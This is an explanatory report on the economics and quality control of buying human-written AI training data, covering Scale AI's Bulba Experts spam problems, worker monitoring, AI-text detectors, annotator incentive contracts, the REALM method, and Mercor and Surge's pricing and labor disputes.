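Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much, which fits LIMA's emphasis on a uniform style. Another possibility is that a model learns more easily from text similar to its own. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that a small model reached 17% accuracy when trained on human solutions to competition problems, and up to 23% when trained on solutions from a larger model in the same family. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results.

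At present, a buyer has little reason to commission long worked solutions from people when a strong reasoning model is available to write them. But fifty solutions from volunteers don't prove that people are unable to write useful reasoning, and Du and colleagues remain optimistic that people can.

### The labor behind a small dataset

Zhou and colleagues call the mental effort of constructing LIMA's examples "significant and difficult to scale up", but give no hours or cost. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise measure only the finished program, not the work of finding it. To see how much an example count can leave out, suppose that the work on a dataset like LIMA took the following time:

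| Invented example | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 200 prompts and answers, at one hour each | 200 |
| Reading ten Reddit posts for each of the 150 kept, at two minutes a post | 50 |
| Checking 600 Stack Exchange and wikiHow answers, at three minutes each | 30 |
| Editing 50 existing examples, at 12 minutes each | 10 |
| Designing filters, training trial models and reading their answers | 110 |
| **Total** | **400** |

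If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, the dataset costs $40,000, or $40 per example. The hypothetical vendor in the first section charged about the same, $40.63 per accepted demonstration before set-up, even though LIMA's researchers wrote only a fifth of the answers.

The 750 forum answers were free only because other people had already written them. They contain about 460,000 words. At 500 words an hour and the vendor's $45 an hour, including its mark-up, commissioning them would add about $41,000 and bring the total to roughly $81,000. That would buy 2,000 ordinary demonstrations, excluding set-up costs. On these assumptions, a buyer who had to pay for all the writing would save money only if the 1,000 curated examples trained a model as well as more than 2,000 ordinary ones would. That is plausible for an assistant's tone and format, but less likely for skills such as math, where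 Raghavendra and colleagues found that adding examples kept improving results.

The small reasoning datasets also depended on unpriced work. The whole LIMO team examined candidate solutions together to decide what made one good, then used software to apply its criteria. The s1 team kept only one in 59 of the answers it generated. At an assumed $3 per million tokens and 5,000 tokens per answer, generating all 59,029 would cost less than $900. The hypothetical vendor would charge $1.3 million to write that many, even at half an hour each, so a buyer can afford to be this selective only when a model writes the answers.

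## Scale AI's work for Google: detecting bad work at a large vendor

Scale AI, a San Francisco vendor, buys work from too many freelancers for a few researchers to read every answer, as they could with a dataset the size of LIMA's. It recruits the freelancers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Google was a major customer until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale.

That month, Sam Blum of Inc. magazine published an investigation into Scale's work for Google, based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore summarized it for the technology site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The project, called Bulba Experts, needed specialists in various fields to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, it received a great deal of "spam", the documents' term.

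### What the documents show and what former workers said

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Contributors submitted gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes" | Internal documents |
| Memos and guidelines told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela | Internal documents |
| Many contributors lacked the advanced degrees that the work often required | A former contributor |
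| Nobody ran background checks or verified degrees, even when customers required them | A former Remotasks queue manager |
| Scale had too few people to track down spammers, and once moved 800 of them into the manager's team | The same manager |
| Scale often paid for nonsense, and some banned spammers returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's location | Former contractors |

Scale also advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

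The documents are good evidence that spam reached Scale and that its managers knew. The evidence that checks were missing is weaker, because it comes from a few people. The queue manager, who reviewed contributors' work, could see what arrived in that queue but may not have known what other teams checked.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place" to remove spam before customers received the data. This is compatible with the documents, which describe the work contributors submitted rather than the data Scale delivered. Neither side gave the share of submissions that were spam or the share that reached Google. Landymore wonders whether bad data could explain errors in Google's AI Overviews, but offers no evidence. It is also unclear how much of the work was demonstrations, though the complaint about "thought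 processes" suggests contributors had to write out some reasoning.

Business Insider published its own investigation of Scale that month. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 documents that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. The documents listed some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned", so Scale did act against individual workers, sometimes by mistake.

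If the former workers are right, Scale accepted people without checking their qualifications and relied on reviewers to catch bad work. An invented example shows why that is risky, using the vendor's prices from the first section of $22.50 to write an answer and $10 to review it.

| | Normal month | Influx of spam | Influx with overloaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers, as a share of submissions | 20% | 50% | 50% |
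| Share of bad answers that reviewers reject | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of good answers that reviewers reject | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Bad answers, as a share of those accepted | 5% | 17.4% | 34.5% |
| Cost per accepted answer, before set-up | $40.63 | $56.52 | $44.83 |

The influx more than triples the share of bad answers in the accepted data, even if reviewers are as careful as before. When the reviewers fall behind, that higher share doubles. The acceptance rate and the cost move back towards normal, however, so a buyer who watched only those two figures would think the problem was nearly solved.

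### Tests and identity checks

An entry test makes candidates do sample tasks before they can earn money. OpenAI and Meta both graded candidates' written answers in such tests. But a test taken at home measures what someone can produce with any available help, such as a chatbot or a friend who has already passed. It is also a weak predictor of how hard the person will work once hired.

Tests are especially hard to run in specialist fields, because the vendor needs an expert to grade the answers. Requiring a degree is cheaper, but it works only if someone verifies the degree. In Hartmann's study, Prolific workers who reported expertise in English labeled pronouns no better than those who did not.

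Identity checks link an account to a person, so they can stop a banned worker from opening another account even if the worker uses a VPN to get around a country block. Outlier's workers must submit identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

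However, the person who passes the check may not be the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work. Owners of accounts based in the US or Europe hire people elsewhere, usually in the Global South, to do the tasks and split the wage with them. One Facebook advertisement led to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", though AlgorithmWatch found no sign that Remotasks was officially connected to it.

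The person renting an account may be competent, but the test score and degree attached to it belong to someone else. Removing whole countries from a project probably makes this problem worse, because it excludes good writers along with spammers and gives both a reason to rent an account. Repeating the face check at random moments would make renting harder, but it would also interrupt honest workers.

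### Hidden test items, duplicates and review

A hidden test item looks like ordinary work, but the vendor already knows the right answer. A worker who guesses carelessly on a fifth of all items, and fails every test item they guess on, has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of going undetected after ten hidden tests. After twenty, the chance is about 1%.

This works well for labels, but a request for a cover letter has thousands of acceptable answers, so someone has to read and grade each response. The vendor can add screening questions with a single right answer, as Ye and colleagues did, but a spammer who pastes every prompt into a good chatbot will pass them. Workers can also share the test items, and the items become useless if the vendor leaves them in a public document.

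Duplicate assignments give the same task to two or more people. When people label data, a disagreement suggests that somebody may be wrong. But two good writers will nearly always produce different text, so a difference between their answers isn't evidence of a mistake. Close similarity may even be a bad sign, since two people using the same chatbot are likely to submit similar answers. A reviewer can compare the two answers and keep the better one, but the vendor then pays for two answers to get one demonstration. Duplicating only a tenth of the prompts would add $2.25 to the average writing cost at the invented vendor's price. That would be enough to compare writers, but it would leave the answers to the other 90% of prompts unchecked.

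Review by a second person is the only one of these methods that examines each answer on its merits. But a quick reader judges what is visible on the page, such as grammar and tone, which take seconds to assess. Checking a date or running a program takes minutes, and judging a legal argument may require a lawyer. None of the four criteria in Llama 2's review stage covered factual accuracy. The reviewers may also come from the same pool as the writers and be paid by the item, which gives them the same reason to hurry. A vendor can check reviewers by slipping answers with known errors into their queues, so hidden test items may be more useful for testing reviewers than for testing writers.

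### Tracking time and keystrokes

Time tracking can identify answers submitted too fast to have been typed, such as 400 words after 40 seconds. But workers can easily meet a minimum time by leaving the page open, and those paid by the hour earn more by doing so. Keystroke records are harder to fake because they show whether text was typed gradually or pasted all at once. Even then, some honest workers paste answers they drafted in a word processor, and a dishonest worker can retype a chatbot's answer.

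This kind of monitoring is also intrusive. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, which it announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. The complaints also object that Outlier repeated its identity checks without explanation.

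Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). The complaints do not show whether the tracking improved the data, but they suggest that Outlier's workers now face much closer monitoring than the former workers described on Bulba Experts. The two accounts concern different years, however, and may concern different projects.

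### Model-written submissions

Workers began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. The researchers used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize synthetic text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

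A follow-up from the same year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate of model use at about 30% on a summarization task when workers had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

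These estimates are three years old and cover a task that chatbots do well, so they are a poor guide to how many specialists use chatbots today. Reviewers have trouble catching this use because a model-written answer may be better than the one the worker would have written, and a reviewer who looks only at quality should accept it. The buyer still loses, because it has paid a person's wage for text it could have generated for a few cents. The text also has the same model habits that the buyer may have wanted human writing to correct.

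Automatic detectors such as ZeroGPT estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it. Suppose that a model wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It will flag 80 model-written answers and 45 human ones, so 36% of its flags will be false. If a vendor banned people after one flag, an honest worker who submitted 50 answers would have a 92% chance of being banned, assuming the errors are independent.

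The errors are probably not independent, because a detector may react to how a particular person writes. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors, including ZeroGPT, on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as machine-written. They were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, but the result matters for Bulba Experts, where the former queue manager remembered many contributors who were not native speakers. Waiting for several flags before banning someone would not protect a writer whose ordinary style sets off the detector every time.

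Some people do much better than that. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used chatbots for writing read 300 articles and judged whether a model had written each one. Their majority verdict was wrong only once. A vendor could therefore use software to choose which answers such people should read. But five readers per answer would be expensive, and demonstrations are often much shorter than articles, which leaves less text to judge. A vendor would also need to let workers appeal, for instance by showing their drafts.

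### What a clean sample shows

Reviewing every answer is expensive, so a buyer may check a random sample of a delivery instead. If a share p of the items is bad, the probability that a random sample of n contains no bad items is

`(1 − p)^n`

With 2% bad and 180 items checked, this is 0.98^180, or about 2.6%. A buyer who finds nothing wrong in 180 items can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 2% are bad. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

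`p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

For 180 items this gives about 1.7%. Lower limits need much larger samples. The costs in the table assume $10 per review.

| To rule out a bad share of | Clean items needed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $590 |
| 2% | 149 | $1,490 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the delivery, so a large order needs a smaller share of its items checked. But the calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every bad item. If a checker notices only half of them, a delivery with 2% bad items will pass a check of 180 items about 16% of the time, and the upper limit on the share of bad items after a clean check doubles to 3.3%. This is a serious problem for written answers, because a confident false statement can look like a true one.

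#### Why it matters who wrote the items

Bad answers usually come in clusters, because a spammer may submit hundreds. In a delivery of 10,000 answers from 100 workers who wrote 100 each, two spammers whose answers were all bad would make 2% of the delivery bad. If the buyer drew 180 answers at random from the whole delivery, the chance of missing both spammers would be about 2.5%, the same as if the bad answers were spread among many workers.

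A checker may find it easier to open a few workers' files and read several answers in each. Reading 20 answers from each of nine workers also makes 180, but there is an 83% chance that neither spammer is among the nine. Reading more than one answer per worker adds almost nothing, since one answer from a spammer is enough to reveal the problem.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. If the checker reads m answers per worker, and ρ measures how alike one worker's answers are in quality (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then

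`n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]`

With m = 20 and ρ = 1, the 180 answers give only as much information as nine independent answers. With ρ = 0.3, they give as much as about 27. If a check then finds no bad answers, the upper limit on the share of bad answers is roughly 10.5%, instead of the 1.7% it would be if all 180 were independent.

A buyer who knows who wrote each answer can use the clustering by reading one answer from each of the 100 workers. This would be certain to expose both spammers, with 80 fewer reviews than the original plan. It would not reliably catch someone who cheats only occasionally, so new workers and those with an earlier failure need more checks.

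Clustering also limits how well a clean sample predicts future work. If 800 spammers join the project in February, as the queue manager said happened to one team, a random sample of January's delivery no longer indicates the quality of new work. The vendor has to assess the new people from scratch, and it needs several answers from each before deciding whom to keep.

### Paying for careful work

Checking can also change how people work if their pay depends on the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. In this case, the employer is an AI company and the employee is an annotator who chooses the better of two answers.

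The annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company cannot observe η. It sees only the results of checking n items, and it must announce in advance how pay will depend on them. The annotator then chooses η to maximize

`G(pay) − E(η)`

where G is the value of the money to the annotator and E is the cost of the effort. The company wants to maximize `μ(η) − pay`, where μ is the value of careful work to it. Effort becomes harder as η approaches 1. Each extra dollar is worth a little less to the annotator than the one before, so the annotator dislikes pay that depends on luck, and the company has to offer more on average to compensate for that risk.

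#### How much a check reveals

The most obvious check is to have an expert judge the same item. The chance that the expert and the annotator agree is

`(1 + cη) / 2`

where c measures how clearly the two people's preferences point the same way. Suppose that on a close call a careful annotator has a 70% chance of preferring the first answer, and so does the expert. Then c is only 0.16. A perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and someone flipping coins agrees 50% of the time. It takes a lot of checks to tell those two apart.

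Liu and colleagues used four existing preference datasets to estimate how many items the company would have to check. For three of them, it would have to check 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, even with the best possible statistical test. An annotator might judge 1,000 items in a week. They point out that with so much checking, the company might as well pay the experts to do the annotation. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its choices were clear.

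They propose giving annotators some items twice without telling them, then measuring how often they repeat their choice. The formula is the same, but c becomes 1 − δ, where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time. The information about η in one check is

`I = c² / (1 − c²η²)`

At η = 0.9, a repeated item gives about 90 times as much information as an expert's opinion on the close call above. When both people have a 95% chance of preferring the same answer, the ratio falls to 1.7.

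This result depends heavily on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. So will someone who asks a chatbot, if it usually gives the same verdict. Both would get full marks under this method, whereas an expert might disagree with their choices.

#### Bonus or sliding scale

Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. One pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if enough checks succeed, and the other raises pay in proportion to the share of checks that succeed. The table gives an example in which the bonus requires matching on at least 18 of 20 repeated items, with δ = 0.1.

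| Share of items judged carefully | Chance of matching on one repeated item | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 59% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 71% |
| 100% | 95% | 92% |

The bonus gives a fairly careful annotator a strong reason to improve, but a careless one could go from 0% to 20% and still have almost no chance of earning it. Even a perfectly careful annotator misses the bonus about one time in 13 through bad luck.

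Liu and colleagues define a contract's loss as how much worse off the company is than if it could observe η directly. As the number of checks, n, grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to `1/√(I·n·log n)` with a bonus and `1/(I·n)` with proportional pay. They prove that no contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than with proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by three-quarters with proportional pay, but by only a little over half with a bonus. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that bonuses were the best kind of contract when workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The new result differs because annotators can choose any level. It applies as the number of checks becomes large, so it does not prove that a bonus is worse after only 20.

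The theory covers choices between two answers, not free-form demonstrations. Repeating a writing task would not work in the same way, because a careful writer will produce different text the second time and may well remember the prompt. A company could instead have a reviewer pass or fail each answer. Paying a fixed amount for each accepted answer is already a form of proportional pay, which Mechanical Turk requesters used for years.

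Whether that encourages careful writing depends on what reviewers can detect. In the model, an annotator can pass more checks only by taking more care. But a writer with a chatbot can pass more reviews while doing less work, so tying pay more closely to the reviews could encourage people to use one. If former contractors are right that spammers on Bulba Experts often received full pay, then pay there did not reliably depend on passing review.

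### Learning whom to trust during training

REALM, the 2026 method that estimates each annotator's reliability during SFT, tries to limit the damage from bad work that has already entered the dataset. It needs no expert checks, only a record of which annotator supplied each label. If there are K possible labels, REALM assumes that annotator i gives label y to question Q with probability

`β_i · p(y | Q) + (1 − β_i)/K`

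where p is the model's own prediction and β_i is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. When every β is 1, this is ordinary SFT.

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 2%. Ordinary SFT would push the model hard towards that choice. REALM multiplies the push by the probability that the label came from knowledge rather than a guess. That probability is about 60% for an annotator with β = 0.95 and under 1% for one with β = 0.1. So the model learns from a surprising label if it came from a reliable person and mostly ignores it otherwise.

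Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on real crowd labels as well as in simulations. In one dataset, 4,048 workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and individual workers agreed with the reference answers between 9% and 100% of the time. The researchers trained on labels from the 150 best and 150 worst workers. The figures are for their mid-sized model.

| Training method | Accuracy, one label per comment | Accuracy, all labels |
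|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| SFT on the majority vote | – | 84.9% |
| SFT on labels from Dawid–Skene, an older method of estimating reliability | – | 91.6% |
| REALM | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The column with one label per comment is closer to how developers buy demonstrations, since they usually pay for one answer per prompt. Voting is impossible with a single label, but REALM still recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the pool included only the best and worst workers, who were unusually easy to tell apart. On a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

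The β values were better for ranking annotators than for estimating how accurate each one was. In simulations with more than two options, annotators who were right 90% of the time received values between 0.81 and 0.99, but those who were right half the time received values between 0.33 and 0.82. A vendor could use the values to decide whose work to read first, but should not fire anyone because of them alone.

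In one simulation, each question had two options, and two of the three annotators chose the wrong one 90% of the time. A model trained with ordinary SFT learned their mistakes and scored 26%, below the 50% expected from guessing. REALM scored 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct answers. Most of the labels were wrong, so the labels alone could not have shown which annotators to trust. REALM probably relied on what the pretrained model already knew. If so, it may work less well on questions the model cannot yet answer, which is where buyers most need experts. It might treat the one expert who disagrees with the model as unreliable.

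Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on free-form demonstrations, which lack the fixed list of labels it needs. They suggest that extending REALM to them would require a reference distribution for each token. Their largest model had only 780 million parameters, and they note that a modern model may already resist some annotators' errors.

Extending REALM to free-form text would not identify who wrote it. REALM gives each account one reliability score, so several people working through one rented account would share a score. A buyer would also need its vendor to supply an anonymous worker ID with every answer. With those IDs, the buyer could check a few answers from each writer, a method that already works for free-form text.

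## Mercor and Surge AI: prices, margins and the move to expert writers

Google's Bulba Experts project needed specialists in 2023. By August 2024, some companies were also hiring lawyers, doctors and scientists to label data, Goldman reported in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (2024). Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up Otherside AI, told Goldman that "middle-school-level data" had once been good enough but developers now needed experts.

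Expert marketplaces supply this work. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting service that matched software engineers in India with US start-ups. It moved into training data in 2024 and 2025, according to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Surge AI has sold data since its founding in 2020 and finds its workers through its subsidiary Data Annotation.

### From an order to a delivery

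Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry. A marketplace like Mercor turns the developer's order into data in roughly these steps:

1. The marketplace advertises for chemists at an hourly rate.
2. An AI system interviews each applicant by video for about 20 minutes, with questions based on the person's résumé and earlier answers. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise.
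3. Successful applicants prove their identity, undergo a background check and sign agreements on confidentiality and ownership of the work.
4. Each chemist writes a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric for scoring other answers. The developer may accept only prompts that its current model gets wrong.
5. Other workers review the answer and the rubric.
6. The marketplace delivers a batch. The developer trains on it, checks the effect and then orders more, changes the instructions or stops.

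Contrary Research reports that Mercor reuses interview results for similar jobs, so a doctor who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it for every project. Automated interviews also let Mercor assess far more people than OpenAI's researchers could have when they graded candidates' writing for InstructGPT. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. But an interview mostly measures how well someone talks about a subject, and someone who does that well may still write poor answers.

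The rubrics can be long. For the first version of APEX, Mercor's benchmark of professional work, about 100 experts helped create 200 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each task would take a professional one to eight hours, and the rubrics averaged 29 criteria.

### Work that stops without warning

Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist, described her work for Mercor in 2026. She had moved into content marketing, but AI had automated much of that work, and she needed money for rent. She interviewed with an AI voice called Melvin, and Mercor then offered her a job and had her install monitoring software on her computer.

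On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and each task took several hours. She enjoyed it and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. It later offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. On that project, tasks arrived in short bursts, and workers stopped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out.

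A later project was almost the same as the first but paid $8 an hour less. Katya also had to find prompts that the model failed on, with no extra time per task. She eventually applied for a job in a coffee shop because she wanted predictable hours, and then one of her Mercor projects restarted.

Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, described a similar experience in Longreads. Between February and April 2026, companies hired her for seven projects across four platforms and dropped her from each. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". The company has also said that project work can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

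The way developers buy data makes such cancellations likely, though two accounts can't show how common they are. A developer can't know how much chemistry data it needs until it has trained on the first batch, and stopping early saves it from buying answers it doesn't need. The marketplace pays contractors nothing while they wait, so they bear most of the cost of the uncertainty.

Shorter time limits for writers may leave the buyer with worse data. One retail specialist's limit for each difficult prompt fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help write the prompts, then had another chatbot make them sound more human.

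### Hourly rates, pay cuts and lawsuits

The table gives advertised rates. Allon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* collected most of the Mercor listings. The highest Surge rate comes from Bloomberg's reporting, relayed in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and the other Surge rates come from Contrary Research's profile of the company. The last row comes from workers' accounts.

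| Work | Company | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners | Surge | Up to $1,000 |
| Doctors and physician assistants | Mercor | $200 |
| Finance experts | Mercor | $150 |
| Specialists in Git, a tool for managing code | Mercor | $90–$150 |
| Engineering, legal, medical and finance specialists | Surge | $75–$150 |
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Mercor | $60–$80 |
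| Basketball experts | Mercor | $45–$70 |
| Generalists | Surge | $25–$50 |
| People tagging Instagram videos | Mercor | $21, later $16 |

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. The doctors' listing paid $100 to $150 in total for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a combined total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 per person per week, or 11 hours' work at Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour in October 2025.

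Mercor cut hourly pay from $21 to $16 in November 2025, when it ended a project for Meta that had about 5,000 people on it and invited them to do the same work under a new project name. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. If Mercor had a 27% gross margin on the project before the cut and kept its price to Meta the same, the cut would have raised that margin to 44%. But nobody has reported the price, and Mercor may have passed the saving on to Meta.

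Marketplaces can stop and start work so freely because they classify workers as independent contractors instead of employees. Workers have challenged this in court:

- A suit filed in Texas in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, as Morse reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026).
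- A California suit against Surge claims millions of dollars in unpaid wages. Surge called it "without merit", according to Contrary Research.
- Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims, according to the law firm King & Siegel, in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

Scale's settlement equaled only 1.4% of its 2024 revenue of about $870 million. Having to treat the workers as employees could cost much more. If taxes and benefits added 20% to Mercor's average pay, an hour of work would cost the company $102 instead of $85. To keep a 33% margin, Mercor would have to raise its price from $127 an hour to $152.

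### Mercor's revenue and margin

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year total, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

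Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its contractors. They receive about two-thirds of that revenue, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* relays a similar Bloomberg estimate of 60% to 70%.

Mercor also reported an annualized rate of $2 billion, and this and the $614 million for six months can both be right if revenue was rising quickly. The $2 billion is June's revenue multiplied by 12, not a year's actual sales, so June brought in about $167 million. That leaves $447 million for January to May, an average of $89 million a month. For example, hypothetical monthly revenues of $63 million, $64 million, $83 million, $105 million, $132 million and $167 million add up to $614 million. They also fit a claim by Brendan Foody,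 Mercor's chief executive, that the annualized rate had doubled from $1 billion in four months.

#### What the margin adds to the price

Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. Gross margin g is the share of the customer's price left after direct costs. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, the mark-up on that pay is

`m = g / (1 − g)`

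A 27% margin is equivalent to a 37% mark-up, and a 33% margin to a 49% mark-up. Contrary Research gives a mark-up of roughly 35% for February 2024, which is a margin of about 26%, close to the 2025 figure.

The last column of the table applies the cost formula from the first section to an invented order, leaving out set-up costs. In this order, an expert spends four hours on an ideal answer and its rubric, and another expert spends an hour reviewing them. Both earn $85 an hour, and 80% of the work passes.

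| Period | Gross margin | Mark-up on pay | Price of an hour | Cost per accepted answer and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 37% | $116 | $728 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | 49% | $127 | $793 |
| Mercor's forecast for 2027 | 46% | 85% | $157 | $984 |
| Mercor's forecast for 2030 | 56% | 127% | $193 | $1,207 |

At the 2026 margin, an accepted answer and rubric cost almost 20 times as much as the ordinary vendor's $40.63 demonstration in the first section, mostly because the expert is paid more and the task takes longer. If pay stays the same, raising the margin from 27% to 33% adds 9% to the cost.

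According to 茄子, Mercor expects its forecast margins to come from growth and a different mix of business, so they may not come from higher hourly prices. For example, it could sell the same evaluation or simulated workplace to several customers, which would add revenue without a matching increase in contractor hours.

Mercor announced in November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation 13 months earlier. The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), describes a network of more than five million paid experts. Mercor pays about 30,000 people a day, so most of that network cannot be working at any one time. The valuation is ten times June's annualized gross revenue, or about 30 times what would be left after direct costs, assuming a 33% margin.

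### Surge's higher prices

Surge grew without outside investors. Its founder, Edwin Chen, started it with "a couple million" dollars of savings and has said it was profitable almost from the beginning. Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 with a staff of 250, not counting its annotators. Scale had less revenue and about four times as many staff. Surge has published no revenue figure since, so it is unclear from public sources whether it is still growing as fast as Mercor.

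Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors, according to Contrary Research. It tries to sell directly to researchers, who may recognize better data and be willing to pay for it. Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year, and Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024.

Even the smallest of these premiums, 50%, would cost the buyer more than it saved through fewer rejected answers. The ordinary vendor in the first section charged $22.50 to write an answer, the buyer spent $10 reviewing it, and 80% of answers passed, so each accepted answer cost $40.63. If a vendor charged 50% more for the writing, each accepted answer would cost $43.75 even if every answer passed. If 95% passed, the buyer would also have to cut review from ten minutes to less than five to save money. At ten times the price, the answers would have to train a noticeably better model to justify the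 expense.

They might do so, since Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different models. But there is little public evidence about Surge's data. In 2022 Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit posts labeled by emotion and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. That check covered short labels, not written answers, and Surge had a commercial interest in finding errors. Its customers' decisions are also inconclusive. Cohere, an AI developer, saw "big lifts" from Surge's data but took its annotation in-house in 2023. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and another rival, Invisible.

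Surge's higher prices may partly reflect higher pay. Contrary Research reports that most competitors pay workers in poorer countries about $5 an hour, whereas Data Annotation advertises at least $25. Surge's margin is not public, so the share of its prices that reaches workers is unknown.

### The risks of sharing a vendor

Scale, Surge and Mercor have all sold data to competing developers. An order can show what a developer's model does badly and how the developer plans to improve it, so each customer depends on the vendor to keep this information secret from the others.

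That arrangement broke down at Scale in June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new superintelligence lab. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale. Meta's stake carried no votes, but it made Meta a major owner of its rivals' supplier, and Wang had run that company while it handled their orders.

Scale's competitors gained business. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Handshake, a job site for graduates that had recently started selling training data, increased its annualized revenue from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion by the middle of the year, according to The Information. Some of this growth would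 have happened anyway, because demand for expert data was rising and Mercor was already expanding quickly.

#### The breach at Mercor

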